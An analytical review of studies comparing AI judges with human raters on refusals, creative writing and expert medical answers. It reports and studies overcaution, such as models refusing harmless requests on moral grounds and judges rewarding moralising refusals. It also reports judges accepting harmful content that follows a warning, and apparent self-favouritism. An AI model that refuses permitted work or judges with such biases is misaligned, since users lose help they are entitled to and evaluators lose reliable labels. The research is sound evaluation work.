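Pasch also estimated how much refusing lowers a response's win rate, controlling for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt and the kind of opposing response. Compared with an ordinary response, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively. The penalty was therefore larger for ethical refusals with users, but larger for technical refusals with both judges. Pasch reports that the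 judges' leniency toward ethical refusals does not extend to technical ones, for which Llama's penalty was 9 points larger than users'.

Pasch calls the leniency a "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from training. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model acting as a judge may recognise an ethical refusal as good behaviour. Pasch did not test this explanation. The users may also have been harsher because it was their own requests that were refused. A human bystander might forgive a refusal more easily than they did, in which case part of the gap is not specific to AI judges.

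### Newer judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for patterns in three AI judges' verdicts on 27,734 human comparisons. For each pattern, they estimated how much more often a response wins when it shows the pattern and an equally long rival shows the opposite. They compared the judges' figures with the human figure.

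Fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing them had an effect on win rate that was about six points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than for humans. For the broader pattern of fulfilling potentially sensitive requests, only Claude clearly differed from humans, with an effect about four points lower. Claude was also the only judge that marked responses down for expressing a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of an AI.

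The paper's abstract says that language models prefer refusals of sensitive requests more than humans do. That describes Claude better than it describes the other two judges. The researchers don't single out Gemini 3 Flash for any of these patterns.

A lower effect also doesn't mean that a judge preferred the refusal. If fulfilling a request raised a response's chance of winning by 20 percentage points with people, and the effect was six points lower with a judge, fulfilling the request would still raise the response's chance with that judge by 14 points.

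The six-point gap and the gap of about 20 points between users and GPT-4o in Pasch's estimate measure different things. Pasch's classifier identifies complete refusals, while the 2026 patterns include any pair that leans even slightly one way, which dilutes the effect of outright refusals. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that newer judges' preferences have moved closer to people's.

Refusals may also explain some of GPT-5.1's apparent favouritism toward OpenAI's models, whose responses it preferred 12 percentage points more often than humans did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not, the pattern for harmful requests was active. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably accounts for some of the difference. Their explanation works if OpenAI's model refused, but they report only that the pattern was active, which could mean either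 fulfilling or refusing the request.

### A judge that usually preferred compliance

Zhang and colleagues examined the split pairs in MultiPref whose prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. When one response complied and the other refused, their judge, an unnamed model from about 2024, chose the complying response in 68% of comparisons, the refusal in 18%, and a tie in 13%.

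The researchers also examined pairs in which both responses refused but only one had a particular trait.

| Trait of the refusal | Judge preferred the refusal with it | Judge preferred the refusal without it | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Prescribes some other solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticises the request or the user's morals | 65% | 25% | 10% |
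| Plainly states that it cannot comply at all | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The judge favoured refusals that gave the user something to do next and marked down those that just said no. More surprisingly, it also favoured refusals that contained criticism. Pasch suggests that users dislike ethical refusals because they sound moralising, so a judge that rewards moralising would disagree with those users. But the traits probably overlap, since a refusal that lectures the user may also be longer and suggest somewhere to get help. The comparison covers one trait at a time, so it can't show which of them the judge was rewarding.

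The researchers' other evidence comes from WildBench's real user requests. They used a reward model to predict which prompts would divide people, then read the 50 with the most predicted disagreement. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. A judge that preferred the refusal 13% of the time would still choose compliance in all 21 cases about once in 20 tries. Nobody collected human votes on these prompts, so the result shows that the judge favors compliance but not how much its preferences differ from people's.

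### Preferring compliance, but less than users do

A judge can prefer compliance overall and still prefer it less than users do, as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both did in Pasch's data. GPT-4o ranked ethical refusals below the opposing response 50% of the time and above it 31% of the time, while users ranked them below it 51% of the time and above it only 8% of the time. Neither judge favoured ethical refusals overall, though the phrase "moderation bias" may suggest otherwise.

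Pasch worries about a feedback loop in which judges reward refusals and developers then train models to produce more of them. On average, a chatbot trained on GPT-4o's labels would still learn to avoid ethical refusals, because they lose more often than they win in those labels, but it would learn this less strongly than a chatbot trained on users' votes. For the loop to increase refusals, there would have to be prompts on which the judge prefers them. There probably are some, but averages over all prompts don't identify them.

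The reconciliation works less well for MultiPref. On the split pairs, the judge favored compliance by 50 percentage points (wins minus losses). Each pair had four annotator votes, with at least one for each side, so the annotators could have favored compliance by at most 50 points (75% minus 25%), and only if three of the four chose it on every pair. The judge therefore leaned toward compliance at least as much as the annotators did, and almost certainly more, which is the opposite of what Pasch found.

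The way Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs could produce this reversal by itself. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one complying response and one refusal. All four annotators prefer compliance on 70 pairs, and three of the four prefer it on the other 30. A judge picks the complying response 80% of the time in both groups.

| Pairs | Annotators' margin for compliance | Judge's margin for compliance |
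|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +85 | +60 |
| The 30 split pairs | +50 | +60 |

Across all the pairs, this judge penalizes refusals less than people do, but on the split pairs, where people disagreed, it penalizes them more, even though it behaves the same way on both. Selecting only split pairs removes every case in which people agreed that the model should have answered and every case in which they agreed that it should have refused. A judge's record on the cases where people agreed on refusal matters a great deal for safety.

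Researchers could run the missing comparison on MultiPref's individual votes by taking every pair with one complying response and one refusal, whether or not the annotators split, and comparing the judge's margin with the annotators'. MultiPref's annotators were paid to read responses to other people's requests, so this would also help show whether the gap in Pasch's data comes from the judges or from people rating responses to their own requests.

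### Prompts, judge models and human references

The studies differ in three other ways that could change the result.

Prompts matter because a refusal may be sensible for one request and absurd for another. Pasch's ethical refusals include whatever requests models declined on Chatbot Arena, harmful or not. Wedgwood and colleagues found that two of their three judges differed from people on harmful requests, but only one clearly did on sensitive requests in general. This suggests that the gap between judges and people grows with the seriousness of the request, though two results are weak evidence.

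An experiment that changed only the user's stated motive gives better evidence. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 neutral-sounding requests and gave each a benign and a malicious motive. One request is for classic jokes. In the benign version the user is a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and in the malicious version the user wants to rework the jokes into something offensive.

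The researchers had five reward models and GPT-4o score five styles of response to each request. When the prompt revealed a malicious motive, most of these judges switched from favouring full or partial compliance to favouring refusals, with or without an explanation. The same judge can therefore look strict or permissive, depending on how much the prompt reveals about the user's intentions.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of prompt. In Pasch's data, the penalty for an ethical refusal differed by 12 points between GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compared with 9 points between Llama and the users. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more sharply on 440 requests that sound harmful on the surface. Two of the models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Zhang and colleagues didn't name their judge, so readers can't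 tell how much of its preference for compliance was peculiar to that model.

The studies also differ in whose judgments they compare the judge against. Pasch used the votes of people who wanted an answer. MultiPref used paid annotators, and the comparison included only pairs on which they disagreed. A study could also use annotators who apply written safety rules, and their labels can reverse the direction of a judge's apparent error.

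Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. AI safety institutes and other government bodies, led by Singapore's, tested two open models in ten languages with prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. An AI judge and human annotators labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable. The judge differed from the annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and the highest rate was 18.9%, in Japanese. These rates don't compare directly with Pasch's because the labels were for single responses, not preference comparisons.

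The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the response as factual and suitably cautious, but the annotator rejected it because its detail seemed to endorse testing the man's hair.

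Pasch's figures suggest that users would have agreed with the judge on responses of this kind. Ethical disclaimers, which voice a concern and then answer, won 38% of comparisons and lost 34% with users, and won and lost equally often with both judges. Users and judges treat a warning followed by an answer much like an ordinary response, while safety annotators may regard it as a failure. Judges seem to favor refusals more than users do, but at least one judge seemed more willing than safety annotators to accept harmful content.

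### How people react to refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues also tested how people react to the five styles of response. They recruited 480 participants in the United States, who played users with benign and malicious motives and rated 3,840 responses for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and ethical appropriateness. The styles were:

1. a direct refusal with no reason;
2. a refusal with an explanation;
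3. a redirection, which declines but offers related information;
4. partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never says that it is refusing;
5. full compliance.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. Of the four kinds of refusal, they liked partial compliance best and direct refusal least, with explanations and redirections in between. Partial compliance lowered every positive measure by less than half as much as direct refusal did.

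The AI judges often disagreed with this order. They frequently ranked partial compliance lowest, and several reward models ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. Zhang and colleagues' judge, by contrast, marked down refusals that only stated an inability to comply. The malicious motives were explicit in the 2025 experiment, which may have made a direct refusal seem more appropriate.

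The participants' preference for full compliance doesn't show that people would approve of a model that gave real help with a crime. The researchers had screened every response for harmful content, so complying with a malicious user meant, for instance, telling some old jokes. The researchers also assigned the motives as roles and could not check whether participants kept to them.

Conversation logs show what users do after a refusal, whereas ratings and votes record what people say about it. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses logs from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to estimate how often a refusal makes a user stop. The method relies on the randomness in a model's output, which can lead a model to refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another, so the prompt cannot explain the difference. In one pair, two users asked Vicuna 13B, an open model, for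 a gangster's violent speech to his younger brothers. The model refused one user, who sent nothing more, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

Kireyev compared refused and answered conversations, adjusting for the prompt's content and its score from an automatic moderation system. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first response. The logs covered 15 models, some with two user groups, and 13 combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate.

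| Result | Combinations | Effect of a refusal on the chance of another message |
|---|---|---|
| Clear loss | 7 | 3 to 17 points lower |
| No distinguishable effect | 6 | Estimates from 5 points lower to 8 points higher |

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 lost the most, 17.4 points, and two later versions lost 13.4 and 9.8. The loss also depended on who was using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o lost 7.6 points with ordinary WildChat traffic, but 2.9 with a sample that had many risky prompts.

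For Koala 13B, an open model, the adjustment reduced the gap between refused and answered conversations from 21 points to 3. Most of the raw gap arose because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. The estimates still assume that nothing else in the prompt, such as a jailbreak phrase the adjustment missed, influenced both the refusal and the user's next step.

Another message is not always a good sign, either, because the user may be retrying a request the model refused. GPT-3.5's refusals seemed to raise the chance of another message by 8 percentage points, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no effect. Of all messages after its refusals, 41% were empty, which made the model generate a new response and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the request.

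### Whether user votes are the right reference for safety

For a harmless request, the user's vote is a sensible reference. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a computer process on the grounds that killing is wrong, the user is well placed to say that the response failed. Some of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data must be of this kind, and a judge that rates them more favorably than users do hides a real defect in the model.

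A harmful request is different because the person who may be hurt usually has no vote. Someone who asks for a stranger's address will probably vote for the response that supplies it. That vote records the user's satisfaction at getting what a refusal was meant to withhold. Pasch also cautions against treating users as the gold standard, since a service may have legal duties or young users to protect. Kireyev similarly warns against optimising a model for engagement alone, because the log study measures the downsides of refusals but not the harm they prevent.

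In the 2025 experiment, participants' views of what was ethically appropriate depended strongly on the style of response they had seen, even after the researchers controlled for the motive, which had a negligible effect on their ratings. They also rated partial compliance as more transparent than a direct refusal, although the researchers had designed it to be vague and to hide that the model was withholding something. Ratings like these are useful for choosing a polite way to refuse, but not for deciding when a model should refuse.

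A fairer test of a judge would therefore sort requests by harm before comparing labels. The reference could be users' votes for harmless requests and labels from people applying a written policy for harmful ones. Pasch's classifier can't do this sorting because it records the reason a model gave for refusing, not whether the reason was justified. It counts refusing a harmless question on moral grounds as an ethical refusal, the same as refusing to help with a murder.

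Policy labels also have weaknesses. In the multilingual test, most languages had only a few annotators, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The labels also depended on local law. The Cantonese annotation applied the legal and cultural setting of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which invalidated some prompts meant to test malicious use. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer guidance for borderline cases, several annotators from different backgrounds, and automatic flags that send doubtful responses to a person.

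## Creative writing: WritingPreferenceBench

Aesthetic taste was one cause of the split votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative writing, is meant to test judges on taste alone. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Correctness* that 14 AI judges matched its human labels on an average of 53.9% of pairs, which they call indistinguishable from chance. But the judges weren't guessing, because all of them tended to side with the annotators on certain kinds of writing and against them on others.

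### How the benchmark tries to isolate taste

Two creative writing instructors drafted outlines for 51 kinds of writing, including fairy tales, slogans and meeting minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors checked. One prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's refrigerator that no longer cools and is used as a cupboard. Twenty models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, each wrote five responses to every prompt. The researchers then narrowed down the responses in three steps.

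1. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses, for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.
2. Annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 (incoherent or irrelevant) through 1 (formulaic) and 2 (competent but predictable) to 3 (creative and fit for publication).
3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths didn't differ greatly.

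This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Four trained annotators scored the English responses and seven scored the Chinese ones, so the human labels reflect the tastes of a very small group.

The steps only partly isolate taste. The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long responses account for much of that gap, though the median preferred response is still about a fifth longer. The annotators' guidelines also covered whether a response met every constraint in the prompt, whether its structure was logical and, for non-fiction, whether its facts were right, so some labels probably reflect competence rather than taste.

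### Is 53.9% distinguishable from chance?

The judges, mostly models from 2025, worked zero-shot, without any training for the task. Each read both responses and picked the better one based on creativity, style and emotional resonance. Doubao 1.5 Pro was the most accurate in English (68.7%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.7%) and Claude 4 Opus (61.0%). The least accurate were OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (48.1%) and Qwen3 235B (46.4%). The paper reports almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (r = 0.08), but with only 14 judges, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

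The three best judges all belong to model families that also wrote responses for the benchmark. Favouring their own family's writing may have raised their accuracy on pairs where the annotators preferred that writing too. The paper does not break down results by which model wrote each response, so it does not show whether this happened.

If a judge guessed on 1,800 pairs, its score would vary around 50% with a standard error of

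√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,800) = 1.2 percentage points

The judges did better than chance, but by too little to be of much use. Their score of 53.9% is 3.3 standard errors above chance, and a judge that guessed would land that far from chance only about once in a thousand tries. Averaging over several judges can't make the standard error larger than it is for one. Pairs that share a prompt aren't fully independent, which does make it larger, but it would have to grow by about 70% for the score to be consistent with the paper's claim.

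Their lead comes from the English pairs. They averaged 55.5% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. The Chinese average is consistent with guessing on 600 pairs, but nine judges scored more than two standard errors from 50%, five above and four below. On 58% of the Chinese pairs, the lowest-scoring judge, o3, picked the response that the annotators had rejected.

### Variation by genre

Ying and colleagues emphasise how much a judge's accuracy changes with genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of comparisons between English poems but 34.8% of those between English scripts. The researchers infer that judges rely on superficial markers of genre.

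Small samples account for some of these swings. Scores for English poetry move in steps of four points, which implies 25 pairs. Chinese poetry scores move in steps of one eleventh, which implies 11 pairs, although the paper reports at least 20 pairs per category in each language. The same method gives a count for every genre, and the counts add up to exactly 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. The table lists these counts with the average accuracy of the 14 judges.

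| Genre | English pairs | Average accuracy | Chinese pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 242 | 62% | 107 | 46% |
| Promotional writing | 227 | 60% | 118 | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56% | 59 | 61% |
| Fiction | 321 | 53% | 172 | 66% |
| Humour | 205 | 49% | 109 | 45% |
| Poetry | 25 | 65% | 11 | 56% |
| Scripts | 23 | 32% | 11 | 62% |
| Role-play | 29 | 50% | 13 | 47% |

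Every judge scored above 50% on Chinese fiction (51% to 80%) and below 50% on Chinese promotional writing (28% to 48%). These results largely cancel out in the Chinese average, which is why it looks like guessing.

All 14 judges read the same pairs, so their unanimity doesn't count as 14 independent results. Still, a result as low as 38% on 118 pairs is unlikely to be luck. The judges did better on Chinese fiction than on English fiction, so poor Chinese isn't a convincing explanation either. The Chinese annotators may have had a standard for advertising that the judges don't share, but the paper doesn't examine this. For scripts, the low English average comes from 23 pairs and the pattern reverses in Chinese, so there is little evidence that judges are bad at scripts in general.

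### The effect of keeping only agreed pairs

Leaving out the pairs on which annotators disagreed should have made the test easier, just as dropping ties raised GPT-4's agreement with experts on MT-Bench. On an unfiltered sample of creative writing, the judges' average would probably be even closer to 50%.

However, the filter is weaker than it sounds. When three annotators each prefer one of two responses, at least two of them must agree, so the two-out-of-three rule only removes pairs on which somebody scored the responses equally. The one-point gap does most of the filtering, and some pairs can pass it by chance. If two responses are equally good and each annotator gives each of them a 2 or a 3 at random, all three annotators will give the same response a 3 and the other a 2 on one pair in 32. Each prompt had 100 responses before screening, and so up to 4,950 possible pairs, so many could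 pass by chance.

New annotators would agree with a label that arose by chance only half the time. Ying and colleagues don't report how often new annotators agree with the benchmark's labels, so we can't compare the judges' 53.9% with a human score. But disagreement among people can't explain that figure by itself. A judge that always picked the more popular response would match a majority of three annotators on 54% of pairs only if readers were split about 53 to 47 on every pair.

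### The reward model that scored 81.8%

Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models. The four that produce a score directly averaged 52.7%. The other three, from the RM-R1 family, write out their reasoning before they decide. In the abstract, Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for such models, and they conclude in the paper that judging taste may require intermediate reasoning.

Only one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8%, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese. Two related models that also reason before scoring got 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while RM-Mistral-7B, which scores directly, got 62.6%. Reasoning therefore can't explain the best model's lead. Its base model or training data may explain it, and its score suggests that the labels follow a pattern that a small model can find.

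The table of reward-model results also appears to contain an error. AceMath 7B, trained to score mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general model almost four times as large, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, as well as the same average. In the eighth genre, their scores are 48.0% and 49.0%. One row is probably a copy of the other. Removing the copy would raise the average for the direct-scoring models only to about 53.5%, but it would also remove the English evidence for the paper's claim that a 27-billion-parameter model does no better than smaller ones. A smaller problem is that the best model's row gives 85.9% for English scripts, which no whole number of correct answers out of 23 can produce.

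### The 2026 rerun

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) included 263 WritingPreferenceBench pairs in LongJudgeBench, a benchmark otherwise made up mainly of reports and analyses. They tested seven models, one of them with and without its reasoning mode, and showed every pair in both orders. Average accuracy was 57.7%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The sample is too small to show that these judges are better than the earlier ones.

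Chen and colleagues also report how often each judge reversed its choice when the responses swapped places. A reversal counts as one right and one wrong answer, so we can calculate each judge's accuracy on the pairs where its choice stayed the same.

| Judge (no rubric) | Accuracy, both orders | Reversed its choice | Same choice as annotators in both orders | Opposite choice in both orders | Accuracy without reversals |
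|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 63.9% | 56 pairs | 140 | 67 | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 42 | 141 | 80 | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 47 | 132 | 84 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 113 | 98 | 52 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.4% | 163 | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9% | 28 | 133 | 102 | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 121 | 78 | 64 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 207 | 31 | 25 | 55% |

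GPT-4o-mini and Kimi K2.6 both have low accuracy, but for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini chose by position on most pairs. Kimi was the most consistent judge, but on 102 pairs it chose the text that the annotators had rejected, regardless of which text came first. DeepSeek V4 Flash contradicted itself on more than half the pairs but agreed with the annotators on 72% of the rest.

Adding a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, hardly helped. The average rose from 57.7% to 57.8%, and only GPT-5.2 improved, by 4.6 points.

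Instructions made more difference in a study of advertising. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 advertising and marketing practitioners to compare 11,012 pairs of short campaign ideas and insights from 16 models. Three AI judges compared the same pairs under three different prompts. The correlation between a judge's ranking of the models and the practitioners' ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. When GPT-4o judged insights about a brand, changing the prompt raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.52. However, the practitioners saw little difference between the models, and the top one would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. Small errors can reorder models that close together, so the low correlations don't show how often a judge got an individual pair wrong.

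In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), human reviewers and an AI judge compared 30 pairs of responses twice, once for how well they followed the instructions and once for creative quality. The judge gave the same verdict as the reviewer on 63.3% of pairs for instructions and 40.0% for creative quality, with ties allowed. Position bias doesn't explain the difference, because reversing the order of the responses changed the judge's verdicts on creative quality less often than its verdicts on instructions. But the test was small, with one reviewer per pair, and the difference amounts to only seven pairs.

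### LitBench and the votes of Reddit readers

Judges look much better on LitBench. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum on the website Reddit where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for those they like. The better story in each pair is the one with more votes. To make the votes a fairer measure, the researchers required:

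- at least 10 votes for every story;
- a difference of at least 25% between the two stories' votes;
- a later posting date for the winner, so that it hadn't won by being visible for longer;
- as many pairs with a shorter winner as with a longer one.

This produced 2,480 test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes on 73.1% of them, DeepSeek R1 on 71.0% and GPT-4.1 on 70.2%. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 58.1%. The best reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%, about five points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

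Reasoning again gave no clear advantage. A reward model trained to explain its choice before giving it scored 72%, while versions that answered directly scored 78%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a trained model that reasons about pairs. Its comparison figures for Claude and for direct-scoring models match LitBench's. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on how developers train the model.

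Several differences could explain why judges score around 70% on LitBench and 54% on WritingPreferenceBench. The LitBench label combines the votes of at least 14 readers for the winning story, and a crowd's taste is probably easier to predict than that of three annotators. The LitBench judges also had better prompts. Fein and colleagues tried six on 500 other pairs and chose the best for each model family. Three of the six told the judge to predict Reddit votes. Some judges may also have seen the LitBench stories in training, since the test set begins in January 2023. Genre explains little of the gap, because the judges on WritingPreferenceBench averaged only 53% on English fiction.

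The most important difference is probably that people wrote the LitBench stories, while models wrote every response in WritingPreferenceBench. Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while losing ones could be dry or hard to follow. Models write fluently by default, so a judge may find fewer such clues when comparing two of their stories.

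Fein and colleagues tested this indirectly. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowdworkers, 10 to 13 per pair, chose the story the reward model rated higher 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on the human-written stories, did no better than chance on these pairs. Forty pairs are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, but both judges lost most of their advantage over chance on the AI-written stories.

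Reddit votes also have weaknesses as a human reference, because users vote for social as well as literary reasons. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A judge that does well on LitBench can predict this audience's votes, which may not match what a trained annotator would call creative.

### Machine-written stories against human ones

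Neither benchmark has judges compare a human's story with a machine's. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) comes closer. It uses 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 stories that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote from different prompts. The raters, 115 people and one AI judge (Llama 3.3 70B), scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them.

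| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The people's ratings of human and machine stories differed reliably on only two qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and favoured the machine stories on both. The judge rated the machine stories higher on all 11 qualities. Its margin was larger than the people's on nine of them, but not on elaboration or on creativity overall, where the two margins were almost the same (0.10 and 0.11 points). The judge's scores left little room for a larger margin, because it gave every machine story the top score on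 six qualities, including creativity. If a developer turned its creativity scores into preference labels, most comparisons between a human and a machine story would be ties, and all the others would favour the machine story.

Tutone and colleagues describe this as self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so the judge was favouring machine writing in general. The human ratings are also a weak reference. Each story had about two raters, and 91% of raters were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so people who read that version were partly rating a machine's prose.

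The judge also seems to rate creativity differently from people. Its creativity scores correlated most with elaboration (the amount of detail and development) and not at all with surprise, while people's correlated with novelty, originality and surprise. On the human stories, the judge's surprise ratings barely correlated with the readers' (a rank correlation of 0.01), while its elaboration ratings correlated modestly (0.31).

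## Expert subjects, and experts against crowdworkers

Questions about medicine or law often have right answers that few readers can recognise. A crowdworker comparing two meal plans for someone with diabetes may not notice that one is dangerous, and an AI judge may miss it too. On such pairs, a judge could agree with most crowdworkers and still disagree with experts.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

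In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM judge with experts in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 prompts for each field, on subjects such as food allergies and depression, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians, with an average of 10 years' experience, and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 15, compared the 25 pairs in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first with a standard prompt and then with an expert persona (an instruction to act as a dietitian or psychologist). Ten lay users per field, hired through Prolific, also chose the better response in each pair.

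| Agreement on the better response overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, standard prompt | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and experts, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay users, standard prompt | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and lay users, expert persona | 76% | 76% |

The paper's abstract gives only the persona figures, so people who quote 68% and 64% are quoting the more favourable prompt.

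GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, as expected with 25 pairs and one human label per pair. The researchers therefore presumably compared GPT-4 with each group's majority choice, so the persona's four-point gain is one pair in each field.

If so, GPT-4 fell further short of the experts than the table shows. The expert–expert figures measure agreement between individuals, and an expert agrees with the majority more often than with another expert. Across both fields, two experts agreed 73% of the time. A typical expert would then match the majority on between 73% of pairs, if the experts disagreed heavily on a few, and 84%, if they disagreed slightly on all of them. GPT-4 with the standard prompt matched the majority on 62%.

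GPT-4 agreed with the lay users on 40 of the 50 pairs and with the experts on 31. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Szymanski and colleagues report a much stronger result (p < 0.0001), which 50 pairs can't support. They probably counted every participant's vote separately, but ten people who read the same pair don't provide ten independent tests. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 agreed more often with lay users because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the study.

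### What the judge missed

The experts and GPT-4 also answered two narrower questions about each pair.

| Question | Dietitians, standard prompt | Dietitians, persona | Psychologists, standard prompt | Psychologists, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
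| Educational value | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |

Each percentage is based on about ten pairs, because the researchers spread 50 questions per field over five topics. The fall in agreement on clarity from 70% to 40% is therefore a difference of about three pairs.

The written explanations are more informative. One psychologist objected to a response that told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another wanted a response to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often didn't mention these kinds of problems. Its explanations mostly repeated details from the responses and described how well they followed the prompt, while the experts used knowledge that neither response contained.

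GPT-4 and the experts also meant different things by clarity. GPT-4 tended to call the more detailed response clearer, whereas the experts wanted plain language and a sensible order. One psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive–compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. Experts sometimes valued detail, though. A dietitian chose one response because it explained the reason for each food, which would help the client make later choices alone.

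GPT-4 agreed with the experts more readily about referrals, since both favoured responses that referred the reader to a professional. But GPT-4 gave its reasons only after its verdict, in reply to a follow-up prompt, so they may not be what determined the verdict.

### Physicians and the judges of 2026

Newer judges still rank clinical answers differently from physicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence answered them. 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models judged the same pairs that physicians had seen without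 citations.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings of the four systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on half of the pairwise orderings, and −1 when one reverses the other. Four systems have six pairwise orderings, so there are 30 across the five dimensions. The reported averages imply the following counts.

| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Orderings shared with physicians |
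|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury that combines several models | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

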